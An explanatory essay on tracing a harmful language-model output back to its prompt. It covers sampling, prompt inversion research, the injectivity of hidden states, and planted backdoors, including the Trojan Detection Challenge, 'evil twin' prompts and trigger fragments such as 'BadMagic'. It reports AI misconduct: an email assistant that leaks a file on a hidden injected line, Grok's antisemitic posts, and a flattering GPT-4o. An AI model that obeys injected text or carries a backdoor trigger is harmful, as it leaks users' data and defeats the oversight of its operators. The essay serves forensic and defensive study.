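# Whether a harmful AI output can be traced to a unique cause in its prompt

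## What does it mean to say that a prompt caused a harmful output?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its prompt is all the text it has been given when it starts to answer, and its output can be a reply, some code, or a command to another program. When an output does harm, for example by explaining how to make a poison or deleting the wrong files, people usually look in the prompt for the reason. In July 2025, after the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, its developer xAI experimented with the chatbot's instructions and issued a statement blaming three lines in them (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

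Blaming three lines of the prompt could mean that the bot would not have written the harmful posts without them. It could also mean the weaker claim that lines like these make such posts more likely. The two claims need different evidence, and knowing how a model gets from a prompt to an output helps explain why.

### From prompt to output

A model works on tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models' behaviour, defines a token as an atomic unit of text or other data, such as a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. This process repeats for each token in the answer.

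A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If $s(w)$ is the score of token $w$, the probability of drawing it at temperature $T$ is

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

which is the standard formula in lecture slides such as the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*. Suppose that a dangerous request leaves only two serious candidates for the first token of the answer: one that opens a refusal, with score 2, and one that opens a compliant reply, with score 0. (The numbers are invented.) At temperature 1 the compliant opening has a probability of about 12 percent. At 0.5 it falls to under 2 percent, and at 2 it rises to 27 percent. Whichever token comes up is then part of the text that the model continues, so one unlucky draw at the start can tilt everything after it.

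What a prompt $x$ fixes, then, is a probability for every possible output $y$, namely the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The same prompt can yield a harmful answer once and harmless answers the next seven times. Any explanation of what caused the harmful answer must also account for the harmless ones.

Commercial services give varying answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token and chance should play no part. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of the additions affects the total. In one demonstration in the post, adding the same eight numbers in different orders gives 102 different totals. A server processes many people's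 requests together in a batch whose size depends on traffic, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Another person's request that arrives at the same moment can therefore change the scores slightly, which is enough to change the chosen token when two are nearly tied. The post also describes a fix, so exact repetition is possible, but mostly for people who run the server themselves.

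### What a prompt contains and who controls it

Someone typing into a chat window may see only a small fraction of the prompt, and different people control different parts of it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses "context" to mean all the tokens that go into the model when it samples, including system instructions, tools, external data and message history.

| Part of the prompt | Who controls it | Who may be unaware of it |
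|---|---|---|
| System instructions from the model's maker | The company that provides the model | Application developers and users |
| System instructions from the application's developer | The business that built the product | Users |
| User messages | The person or program making the request | |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever wrote the web page, email or file, and the software that selected it | Often everyone in the conversation |
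| Tool results | The program that the model called, and anyone who can influence what it returns | Often the user |
| Earlier turns | The user and the model, and software that trims or summarises the history | Users, as to what the software has cut |

It can be hard to tell what a prompt contained and who wrote it. According to OpenAI, the company may insert system messages that the application's developer doesn't know about, and developers may send "assistant" turns that the model never produced. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, software drops some of it, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. Agents, which are models that use tools in a loop, can also write part of their own prompts. For example, when the history in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code approaches the length limit, the model summarizes it, and the agent continues from that summary and the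 five files it opened most recently.

OpenAI also ranks the parts by authority. Its own system messages outrank the developer's, the developer's outrank the user's, and tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. The ranking sets out what the model should obey, but text with no authority can still strongly influence the output. A second post by Willison (2025) quotes xAI on an example. A user innocently asked Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler".

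### Three questions that people run together

An answer is identifiable when it is the only one compatible with the available evidence. Suppose a friend thinks of two whole numbers and tells you that they add up to 10. Her numbers are not identifiable, since they could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6. Repeating the sum won't help, but if she adds that the numbers differ by 4, they must be 3 and 7. Evidence can also narrow the options without identifying the answer, as it would if she revealed, besides the sum, only that both numbers were positive and odd.

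Suppose a company's email assistant forwards a customer's file to a stranger. Its prompt contained the company's instruction never to ask for confirmation, an employee's request to clear her inbox, and an email with a hidden line asking for the file. An investigator might want to know any of the following.

An investigator needs to ask which prompt the assistant received only when nobody kept a record. She then has to infer the prompt from the output and whatever else she knows about the assistant and its users.

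An investigator who wants to know which part of the prompt mattered has the text of the prompt and the output. She may also have access to the same model, in which case she can remove the hidden line, or the instruction about confirmation, and run the rest again.

A tester can ask which inputs, in general, make this assistant leak files even if no incident has occurred. The evidence is the model's behaviour on inputs the tester chooses, and the answer may well be a long list that includes inputs no one has ever sent.

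A complete log shows exactly which prompt the assistant received, but it leaves the other two questions open because it doesn't show what effect each part of the prompt had. The hidden line and the company's instruction might have been harmful only in combination. Or the log might contain two passages that were each enough to cause the harmful output, which is known as overdetermination.

Logs are also often incomplete. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the traces that OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, leaves on disk. They recovered full conversations, tool calls and scheduled tasks, but OpenClaw does not store the prompt as the model received it, and it deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours. An investigator has to approximate the prompt from transcripts and from memory files that may have changed since. Gruber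 and Hilgert add that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs "cannot guarantee a unique explanation" of what the agent did, because the model's decisions are partly random.

Mixing up the questions leads to bad inferences. A tester can find an input that makes the assistant leak without showing that anyone sent it. Proof that a certain email was in the prompt also doesn't establish that the email had any effect.

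### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Statisticians have good reasons for treating what an input tends to do and what produced one particular output as different questions. John Stuart Mill drew this distinction in 1843, between the effects of causes and the causes of effects, and warned that the effects of causes are much easier to study.

*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) gives the example of Ann, who has a headache and wonders whether an aspirin would clear it within half an hour. In a hypothetical large, well-run trial, 30 percent of patients recover in that time with aspirin and 12 percent without it. If Ann resembles the patients in the trial, these results are all she needs to decide, and she should take the aspirin.

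Suppose Ann takes an aspirin and her headache goes away. The trial shows that out of 100 people like Ann, 30 would recover with aspirin and 12 without it. But nobody can observe the same person both with and without the drug on the same occasion, so we can't tell from the trial how many people belong to both groups. If all 12 are among the 30, they would have recovered anyway, and the aspirin cured the other 18, or 60 percent of the 30. If none of them are, it cured all 30. The probability that aspirin cured Ann is therefore between 60 and 100 percent, and a bigger trial would not narrow that range.

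Knowing that aspirin tends to help people recover does not establish that it caused a particular person's recovery. Similarly, an engineer who runs a prompt a thousand times with a suspicious passage and a thousand times without it learns what the passage tends to do, but not yet whether it caused a particular harmful output.

Courts regularly face this problem. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, describe a suit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes (the general claim) and that it had done so in the individual woman (the individual claim). The court found the general claim unproven for doses up to 40 mg, allowed that it might be considered for 80 mg, and held that nobody could establish the individual claim in the two test cases. The individual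 claim is awkward because, as Dawid and Musio point out, it involves no unknown event. The woman took the drug and has diabetes, and only the connection between the two is in doubt. An investigator with a perfect log is in the same position. The log contains both the passage and the output, but searching it further will not show whether one caused the other.

Researchers disagree about whether the two problems need separate treatment. Judea Pearl, whose structural causal models are widely used in the field, handles both with the same mathematics. Dawid (2014) considers this a mistake in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he says that Pearl's method works for the effects of causes but runs into too many ambiguities with the causes of effects. Whichever view of the mathematics is right, the question about a single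 case is what would have happened on that occasion if the prompt had been different. Test runs can inform a judgement about this, but no one can observe it because it never happened.

"Otherwise" also needs defining, and the facts alone may not settle what it means. Dawid and colleagues mention the lawsuits in which public authorities sought to recover the health costs of smoking from tobacco companies. A company could reply that smokers die younger and so cost the health service less. Courts have usually refused to hear that defence. As a matter of policy, they compare the real world with one in which people live just as long but in better health. Someone investigating the email assistant must similarly choose whether to compare the actual prompt with one that lacks the company's instruction about confirmation or with one that has a more careful instruction. The two comparisons can lead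 to different conclusions, and choosing between them is partly a judgement about what the company should have done.

### A cause given a particular model

All of this assumes a fixed model, but another model given the same inbox may ignore the hidden line. The model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its scores) are causes of the output in the same sense as the prompt, and so are the training data and the software around the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's products as including memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement as well as the model.

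In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors include training and software. Contextual factors include the task and the web pages an agent reads. The third group is errors in the agent's own understanding or decisions, which arise from the other two. When a malicious page tricks an agent into sending out private data, they count both the page and the software's failure to filter it as causes. They classify the system prompt as a system factor because it stays the same between uses, even though the model reads it as text like the rest of the prompt.

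Some incidents have little to do with the prompt. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. Searching users' messages would not have revealed those changes.

More often the prompt and the model both contribute, and people blame whichever one they are focused on. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown* quotes xAI's statement about Grok, which put the root cause in a code update that was "independent of the underlying language model". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, complained that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model. These accounts are compatible.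 The instructions could have set off the posts in a model that was prone to them, and a different model might have produced civil posts from the same instructions. "This passage caused the output" is always short for "this passage caused it, given this model, this software and these settings".

Engineers, courts, injured parties and regulators still have reasons to want a single cause. Engineers want something to repair, so they only need to know the effects of causes. If deleting a line stops the behaviour, they can delete it without settling what happened on any one occasion. Courts and injured parties want to hold someone responsible for a particular event, so they need to know what caused that event, which is harder to establish. Because a different party controls each part of a prompt, identifying the part that caused the harm does much to identify the party responsible. Regulators want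 a report, and the third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for a "root cause analysis" of serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had not yet described how to carry one out.

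## Can the prompt be recovered from the output?

Suppose the company behind the email assistant kept no log, and only the assistant's output remains. Researchers call recovering the prompt from the output "prompt inversion", and simple arithmetic makes it seem impossible.

### More prompts than answers

Take a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and have the software always pick the most probable token, so that each prompt leads to exactly one answer. There are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, but only $50{,}000^{20}$ possible answers of 20 tokens. Dividing the first number by the second gives

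$$\frac{50{,}000^{100}}{50{,}000^{20}} = 50{,}000^{80} \approx 10^{376}$$

On average, therefore, at least that many prompts lead to each answer the model produces. The average is higher if the model never produces some of the possible answers, because the prompts are then divided among fewer answers. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help recover the original prompt, since all of those prompts lead to the same answer.

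The counting argument doesn't estimate the number of plausible prompts, which is what matters to an investigator. Nearly all the prompts it counts are random strings of word fragments that nobody would type. Its figure is also an average. A very short answer can have many plausible sources. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both yield "2". But an answer that repeats its prompt word for word may have only one plausible source. The argument doesn't apply when the answer is longer than the prompt, because there are then enough possible answers for every prompt to have its own.

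### Weighing the candidates

If several plausible prompts could have produced the output, the investigator can still ask how probable each one is. Bayes' rule gives the answer. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$,

$$P(x \mid y) \propto P(y \mid x)\,P(x)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that the prompt yields the output, which anyone with access to the model can calculate or estimate. The second is the prior, the probability of the prompt before anyone saw the output. It can't be calculated from the model because it depends on who uses the assistant and what they tend to send.

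Suppose an assistant receives either an ordinary request, which yields a particular harmful output 1 percent of the time, or an attack, which yields it 50 percent of the time. If 90 percent of conversations begin with the ordinary request, then out of 1,000 conversations, the 900 ordinary requests produce 9 harmful outputs and the 100 attacks produce 50. The probability that a harmful output came from the attack is therefore 50/59, or about 85 percent.

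Now suppose attacks make up only 1 percent of conversations. The 990 ordinary requests produce 9.9 harmful outputs on average, and the 10 attacks produce 5. An ordinary request is now the more likely source of a harmful output, at about 66 percent, even though each attack is fifty times as likely to cause harm. The model and the output are the same in both cases; only the share of attacks differs, and the output contains no information about that share.

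An incident usually leaves the investigator with only one output, but more outputs from the same prompt would help. In the second case, two independent outputs, both harmful, would raise the probability of the attack from 34 to 96 percent.

### What the experiments recovered

Most researchers who work on inversion train a second model, an inverter, on a large collection of prompts and their outputs, then test it on prompts it hasn't seen. The inverter learns a prior from its training prompts, so it does best when the test prompts come from the same collection.

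*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) started this line of work with Llama 2, a small open model from Meta. Its inverter used the probabilities of all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary just before the model wrote its first word, rather than the text of the answer. From these probabilities alone, it reconstructed 27 percent of the test prompts exactly, and 23 percent for the version of Llama 2 trained for chat. An inverter trained on text written by the chat version reconstructed none exactly.

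The list of next-token probabilities is so informative about the prompt because it includes tokens that almost never appear in the output. Morris and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym in passages from Wikipedia and found that this still changed the probabilities many tokens later, mostly those of very unlikely tokens. Someone who reads only the model's answer doesn't see these probabilities.

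The inverter that recovered no prompts exactly still scored 90 out of 100 on cosine similarity. To compute this score, another model turns the original prompt and the reconstruction into lists of numbers, and the score measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. A reconstruction can score high even when important details are wrong. One test prompt asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year that *Of Mice and Men* came out. The better inverter, which used the probabilities, reconstructed it as a question about whether *The Catcher in the Rye* won the Pulitzer Prize in 1951. Both questions are about a famous American novel and a prize, but as evidence of what a user asked, the reconstruction is wrong about the book, the author, the prize and the year.

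Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, returned to plain text but gave their inverter 64 different answers to each hidden prompt. Exact recovery rose to 21 percent for the chat version of Llama 2 and 41 percent for the base version. Increasing the number of answers to 256 barely helped, and exact recovery was close to zero on two other collections of prompts. Zhang and colleagues reasonably consider exact recovery unnecessary for cloning a commercial app, because a clone only has to behave like the original, but an investigator who wants to know what somebody wrote needs the exact wording.

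They also describe a prompt that their method could not recover. It tells the model to act as a historical analyst, but to become a futuristic technologist if the user enters "CHANGE". Unless someone happens to type that word, the outputs reflect only the historian role. An instruction to leak files when a certain phrase appears would be just as hard to find.

Guessing a prompt from a single answer carries the opposite risk, of adding things the prompt never contained. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2024) asked GPT-3.5 to guess the prompt, without any training. Given one answer about start-up ideas, GPT-3.5 produced a prompt that mentioned customer service, data analytics and cybersecurity, which were in the answer but not in the user's request. With five answers to compare, it left them out. In an investigation, this mistake would attribute to the user an idea that the model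 had introduced.

The largest gains since then have come from using more probabilities. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, recorded them at up to 64 successive steps of the answer, on the theory that some parts of a prompt affect the probabilities only later in the answer. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable around the time the model wrote "fear". Their method, PILS, recovered 51 percent of prompts exactly for the chat version of Llama 2. On programming prompts from outside the training collection, it recovered 60 percent, compared with 17 percent for the best earlier method.

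On a collection from Anthropic that includes many toxic requests, however, PILS recovered only 13 percent, and only 5 percent when the target was the newer Llama 3. Nazir and colleagues suspect that heavier safety training makes a model harder to invert. If so, prompt inversion works worst in the cases that matter most to someone investigating harm. They also found system messages much harder to recover than user messages. (They don't report cosine similarity at all, on the grounds that it is high for nearly every method.)

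Ye and colleagues returned to the more realistic setting in which only text is available. Their inverter converts the answer into lists of numbers, from which the original model writes a prompt. Given one answer, it recovered an average of 10 percent of user prompts exactly across eight collections, compared with 4 percent for the method of Zhang and colleagues. Given eight answers per system prompt, it recovered two out of 500 (0.4 percent), and its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 93.

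The newest text-only method has the highest reported recovery rate. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict each token from the ones that follow it, so that it can work backwards from an answer to the prompt. They report 65 percent exact recovery from single answers written by Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 100 test prompts of roughly 25 to 30 tokens, and 17 percent for Llama 2. These figures probably don't measure the same thing as the others. Token F1 measures how many tokens two prompts share, and a perfect reconstruction scores 100, so the average F1 can't be lower than the percentage of perfect reconstructions. Yet the paper gives an average F1 of 63.6 next to an exact match of 64.8, and for a rival method 21.0 next to 25.4. "Exact" must therefore mean something looser than an identical prompt, perhaps the share of tokens in the right place.

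Running the method several times on the same answer can produce different prompts that all lead to similar answers. This is useful to an investigator because, when the evidence fits more than one prompt, a list of candidates reflects it more accurately than a single best guess.

### Why hidden states identify the prompt

Looking inside the model gives a very different result. A model processes each token of a prompt in stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a hidden state for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the text so far. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one, two different prompts to a standard language model have different hidden states at their last token. A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs.

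This doesn't conflict with the counting argument. The number of possible prompts is finite, while a hidden state consists of real numbers, so every prompt can have its own hidden state. It is harder to show that no two prompts actually produce the same one.

The proof starts with any two prompts, $s$ and $s'$. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the hidden state at the last token of $s$ in a model with weights $\theta$, and consider the squared distance between the two states:

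$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The prompts collide when this distance is zero. Because the model consists of operations such as additions, multiplications and exponentials, $h$ is a real-analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a thin curve on a flat sheet has no area.

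A single setting of the weights that keeps the two prompts apart rules out the first possibility. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one in which the model's last position attends almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. So the weights that cause a collision form a set with zero volume. Developers draw a model's initial weights at random from a continuous range, so the chance of drawing weights from that set is zero, just as an infinitely sharp dart has zero chance of landing exactly on a given curve. Since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the chance that any pair collides is also zero.

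Nikolaou and colleagues show that training doesn't steer the weights onto a curve where collisions occur, even though the changes it makes aren't random. Each step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is a real-analytic function of the weights. It can stretch and bend the space of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. The probability of a collision therefore remains zero after any finite number of steps.

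One exception is when someone gives two tokens exactly the same numbers at the model's input, so that swapping one for the other makes no difference. The proof also doesn't cover models with non-smooth components, or quantisation, which means rounding a model's numbers coarsely to save memory. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on six models and found no collisions. They also found none when they rounded the weights of several models to 4 bits. However, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports a modest number of collisions when the hidden states themselves are rounded to 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers, but none at 8 bits.

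Every real computer rounds numbers, so the counting argument applies again to long prompts. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, and specifying one token out of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits. Beyond roughly 4,200 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible hidden states, so some prompts must share a hidden state. As before, nearly all of the prompts that do could be gibberish.

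### Reading the prompt back

Even if only one prompt fits a hidden state, an investigator still has to find it. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which uses the fact that the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point.

Suppose the vocabulary has three letters, a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "ab". SIPIT runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" and compares each result with the recorded state at the first position. Only "a" matches. It then tries "aa", "ab" and "ac" against the state at the second position, and "ab" matches. With 50,000 tokens and a 20-token prompt, this takes at most a million trials, rather than the $50{,}000^{20}$ needed to try every prompt. Trying promising tokens first makes it much faster. On GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens without an error, taking an average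 of 28 seconds each.

SIPIT needs the hidden state at every position. The theorem implies that the last state alone is enough to identify the prompt, but nobody, including Nikolaou and colleagues, knows an efficient way to recover the prompt from it. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct 512-token passages from that single state and got only about 5 percent of the tokens right, hardly more than with an untrained model.

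Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried another search method for cases where the states at every position are available. They gradually adjusted a list of numbers until it reproduced the recorded state, then looked for the nearest real token, rather than testing tokens one by one. This recovered 67 percent of 10-token prompts to GPT-2 Small exactly, and 97.5 percent with a longer search that checked more candidates. Most of the errors involved common words such as "the" and "and", whose numerical representations lie close together. The method recovered names, digits and technical terms almost perfectly.

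SIPIT is faster and made no errors on the same kind of prompt, but Słowikowski and Majewski show how to tell whether a recovery is right. When they feed the recovered tokens back into the model, the mismatch with the recorded states is tiny if the recovery is right and about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of the prompt if it is wrong. An investigator can therefore check a recovery without the original prompt, but not from the output text alone, because a wrong prompt can produce the same text.

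### Where the information disappears

The hidden states uniquely determine the prompt, but the answer usually doesn't. To generate each token of the answer, the model turns its last hidden state into a probability for every possible token, and the software then picks one.

The first of these steps loses little information. Nazir and colleagues show that simple algebra can recover the final hidden state from the probabilities, up to a fixed linear transformation, and PILS depends on this. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the injectivity theorem to the probabilities, with the same caveats about rounding.

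Nearly all the information is lost in the second step. Choosing one token out of 50,000 conveys at most 15.6 bits, and much less when the next word is predictable, while the hidden state behind it may take up 65,536 bits. The comparison by Morris and colleagues isolates this step because it used the same model and test prompts in both cases. They recovered 23 percent of the prompts exactly from one list of probabilities, and none from the text.

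If the loss comes from picking tokens, then repeating the pick many times should undo it, because the frequencies of the answers gradually reveal the probabilities. Hu and colleagues prove a version of this. They consider a hidden system prompt $s^*$ and a very large number of answers $y$ to various user queries $q$, and score each candidate prompt $s$ by how surprising it makes the answers on average:

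$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(y \mid q, s)\right]$$

The true prompt always has the lowest score. Another candidate could tie with it only if it gave every answer the same probability as the true prompt does, which the injectivity result rules out for almost all models.

The prompt with the lowest score can be hard to find. Hu and colleagues instructed a model to love a particular animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and tried to recover the instruction from 10,000 of these continuations. Their method identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, but worded the instruction differently. For one model whose prompt began "You love cats", it produced a prompt describing an enthusiastic and knowledgeable assistant that has "a profound love for cats". On average, the true prompts still scored better than the recovered ones (0.410 against 0.437, where lower is better), so the continuations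 contained enough information to tell them apart, but the search didn't find the true prompts.

### Which records support which claims

An investigator's options depend on what someone saved and on whether she already has a suspected prompt or has to search for one. Testing a suspected prompt is far easier than searching, because she can run it through the same model and compare the results with the record. This works even when nobody could have found that prompt from scratch.

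| Surviving record | With no suspected prompt | With a suspected prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One text answer | The likely topic, and sometimes a list of candidates | How it compares with other candidates, given a stated prior |
| Many answers to the same hidden prompt | The gist, except for instructions that no query set off | A much firmer comparison, less dependent on the prior |
| Token probabilities | Often the exact wording, if the prompt is short and of a familiar kind | Strong evidence for or against that exact prompt |
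| Hidden state at the last position only | Very little at present | Strong evidence for or against that exact prompt |
| Hidden states at every position | The exact prompt, with a built-in check | Near-certain confirmation or rejection |

The last three rows apply only if she has the same weights and nearly the same numerical precision. Rounding differs slightly between runs on a busy server, but SIPIT still works if the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

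These records are rare, though, because a company that planned to keep a record would keep the prompt instead. One layer's hidden state, at 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, takes up 8 kilobytes per token, compared with a few bytes for the token itself. Hidden states are more likely to survive by accident, in a cache or in the traffic between two servers. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) treats any system that stores or transmits them as handling a lossless copy of the user's input. That makes them a privacy risk, but it also means they can occasionally help an investigator recover the prompt.

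In the email assistant's case, only the output text survives. If the investigator can get access to the customer's mailbox, she can compare the emails that might have been in the prompt and judge which makes the leak most probable. She can't rule out that another prompt would have produced the same leak, and her ranking is only as accurate as her estimate of how often people send such emails.

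## Is an input that triggers the behaviour the one that was planted or used?

Suppose a tester finds a sentence that makes the email assistant send out a customer's file every time. That sentence may not have caused the original leak. To find out how often a sentence found this way is the actual cause, researchers need cases where the cause is already known, and they can create them by planting a backdoor.

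A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model so that a chosen trigger sets it off. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares it to a conditional instruction: if you see this phrase, do what the attacker wants. The usual way to plant one is to add training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted response. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define the result as a model with two modes. For a trigger $T$ and a prompt $x$,

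$$P(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} P_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \text{ is in } x \\ P_{\text{normal}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The experimenter chooses $T$, so she can give the model to an auditor and check the auditor's answer. Bugs that arise naturally don't allow this check, and *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* gives this as a reason its organisers used planted ones.

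### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A large public test of this kind took place in 2023 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. According to the official description, *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, entrants had to find the hidden triggers for backdoors, also called Trojans, in a language model. The model contained 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target outputs (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). Entrants received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. This was easier than a real investigation, where nobody supplies a list of the harmful outputs or examples of the attacker's triggers.

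The organisers used two measures. Recall measures whether the submitted triggers match the planted ones. It relies on BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short sequences of words two texts share. For a target with planted triggers $Y$ and submitted triggers $X$,

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y \in Y} \max_{x \in X} \text{BLEU}(x, y)$$

so each planted trigger is compared with the submission closest to it. The other measure, the reverse-engineered attack success rate, ignores the planted triggers. The organisers ran each submitted trigger through the model and used BLEU to compare the output with the target. A trigger that produced the target exactly scored 1.

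The winning team scored 0.987 for finding triggers that worked and 0.167 for finding triggers that matched the planted ones. Random sentences in the style of the example triggers score between 0.14 and 0.17 for matching, because they share some words with the planted triggers by accident. The team's 0.167 therefore doesn't mean that it found a sixth of the planted triggers. One standard method in the comparison produced triggers that almost never worked (0.03) and still scored 0.131 for matching. Most entrants came close to a perfect score for working triggers, and even simple trial-and-error methods did well.

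The first author returned to the challenge two years later in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), which reports scores of about 0.99 for finding triggers that work and 0.17 for finding ones that match those planted, against a baseline of 0.14. This isn't independent confirmation, since the data and the author are the same, but the paper adds an explanation, which is that the number of possible triggers grows very quickly with their length. That can only be part of the explanation, because a combination lock also has many possible combinations and only one opens it. There must also be many strings that trigger the behaviour.

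Contest entrants who began a search at a planted trigger could find other strings that forced the target output more strongly. The organisers tried to fix this before the final round. Searches then took longer, but entrants still often found a more effective string than the planted trigger. An auditor who looks for the most effective string will therefore tend to move away from the one the attacker chose.

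### Evil twins

Strings that produce a chosen output also exist in models where nobody has planted a trigger. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took ordinary English prompts, collected 100 outputs from each, and ran an automated search for other prompts that made those outputs as likely as possible. The prompts it found were mostly gibberish but had much the same effect as the originals.

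To measure how alike two prompts are, Melamed and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs they lead to. For an original prompt $p^*$ and a candidate $p$,

$$d(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(y \mid p^*) - \log P(y \mid p)\big]$$

The divergence is zero only if the two prompts give every output the same probability. One original prompt was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4's guess from the outputs was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", a sensible paraphrase with a divergence of 16.3. The search found a string starting with "Produ bundcules" that had a divergence of only 4.4. When the search started from GPT-4's guesses, it improved on them for about 92 of 100 prompts.

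The twins are still imperfect copies. If the logarithms are natural, a divergence of 4.4 means a typical output of the original prompt is about 80 times as probable under the original as under the twin ($e^{4.4} \approx 81$). An investigator who has both prompts could usually tell which one fits the output better, and she would normally doubt that anyone had typed the gibberish. Neither helps if she never thinks of the original. And if she suspects an attack, she can't dismiss gibberish, because attackers do send it.

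Twins also transfer between models, so a string that works on one model may have been made for a different one. Melamed and colleagues tried 100 strings made for Vicuna, a small open model, on other companies' models, and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers fitted the original prompts. Gemini Pro's answers got the top mark for 75 of the strings, and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36.

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) suggests that these strings work through the model's normal way of processing text. The researchers studied 208 ten-token strings, each of which made the open model Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as a passage from Wikipedia did. About a fifth of the tokens could be deleted without changing the continuation. The last token mattered most, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. The rest were either keywords loosely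 related to the topic or fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace. The researchers could pick out the important tokens by eye once they had seen the continuation, and some of the same deletions and swaps had similar effects on ordinary English.

Understanding the strings didn't make them unique, though. Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced each remaining token with 10,000 common alternatives, one at a time. On average, 303 of the alternatives for a token left the continuation unchanged. The median was 15, so a few easily replaced tokens account for most of that average. Each string had about eight tokens left, so an average of roughly 2,400 other prompts differ from it by one token and give the same output.

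### Fragments of a trigger

Inputs similar to a planted trigger can also set off the behaviour. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, trained backdoors into two small chat models so that a trigger would make them answer harmful requests. They then tried pieces of each trigger on 50 such requests. The table gives some of the success rates.

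| Model | Whole trigger | Long fragment | Short fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | "BadMagic": 70% | "BadMag": 66% | "gic": 32% |
| Qwen2.5 | "BadMagic": 50% | "BadMag": 38% | "gic": 6% |
| Llama 2 | "Current year: 2024": 66% | "t year: 2024": 70% | "2024": 54% |
| Qwen2.5 | "Current year: 2024": 58% | "t year: 2024": 46% | "2024": 32% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger "is not unique", but their comparison doesn't include how often the same models answered these requests with no trigger. Training a model on harmful answers may weaken its refusals generally, and if so, Llama 2 might have answered 32 percent of the requests even without "gic". The result for the Qwen2.5 model with the "BadMagic" backdoor is more convincing. That model answered only 6 percent of requests with "gic", so its rate without a trigger is probably low, and "BadMag" probably did raise it to 38 percent.

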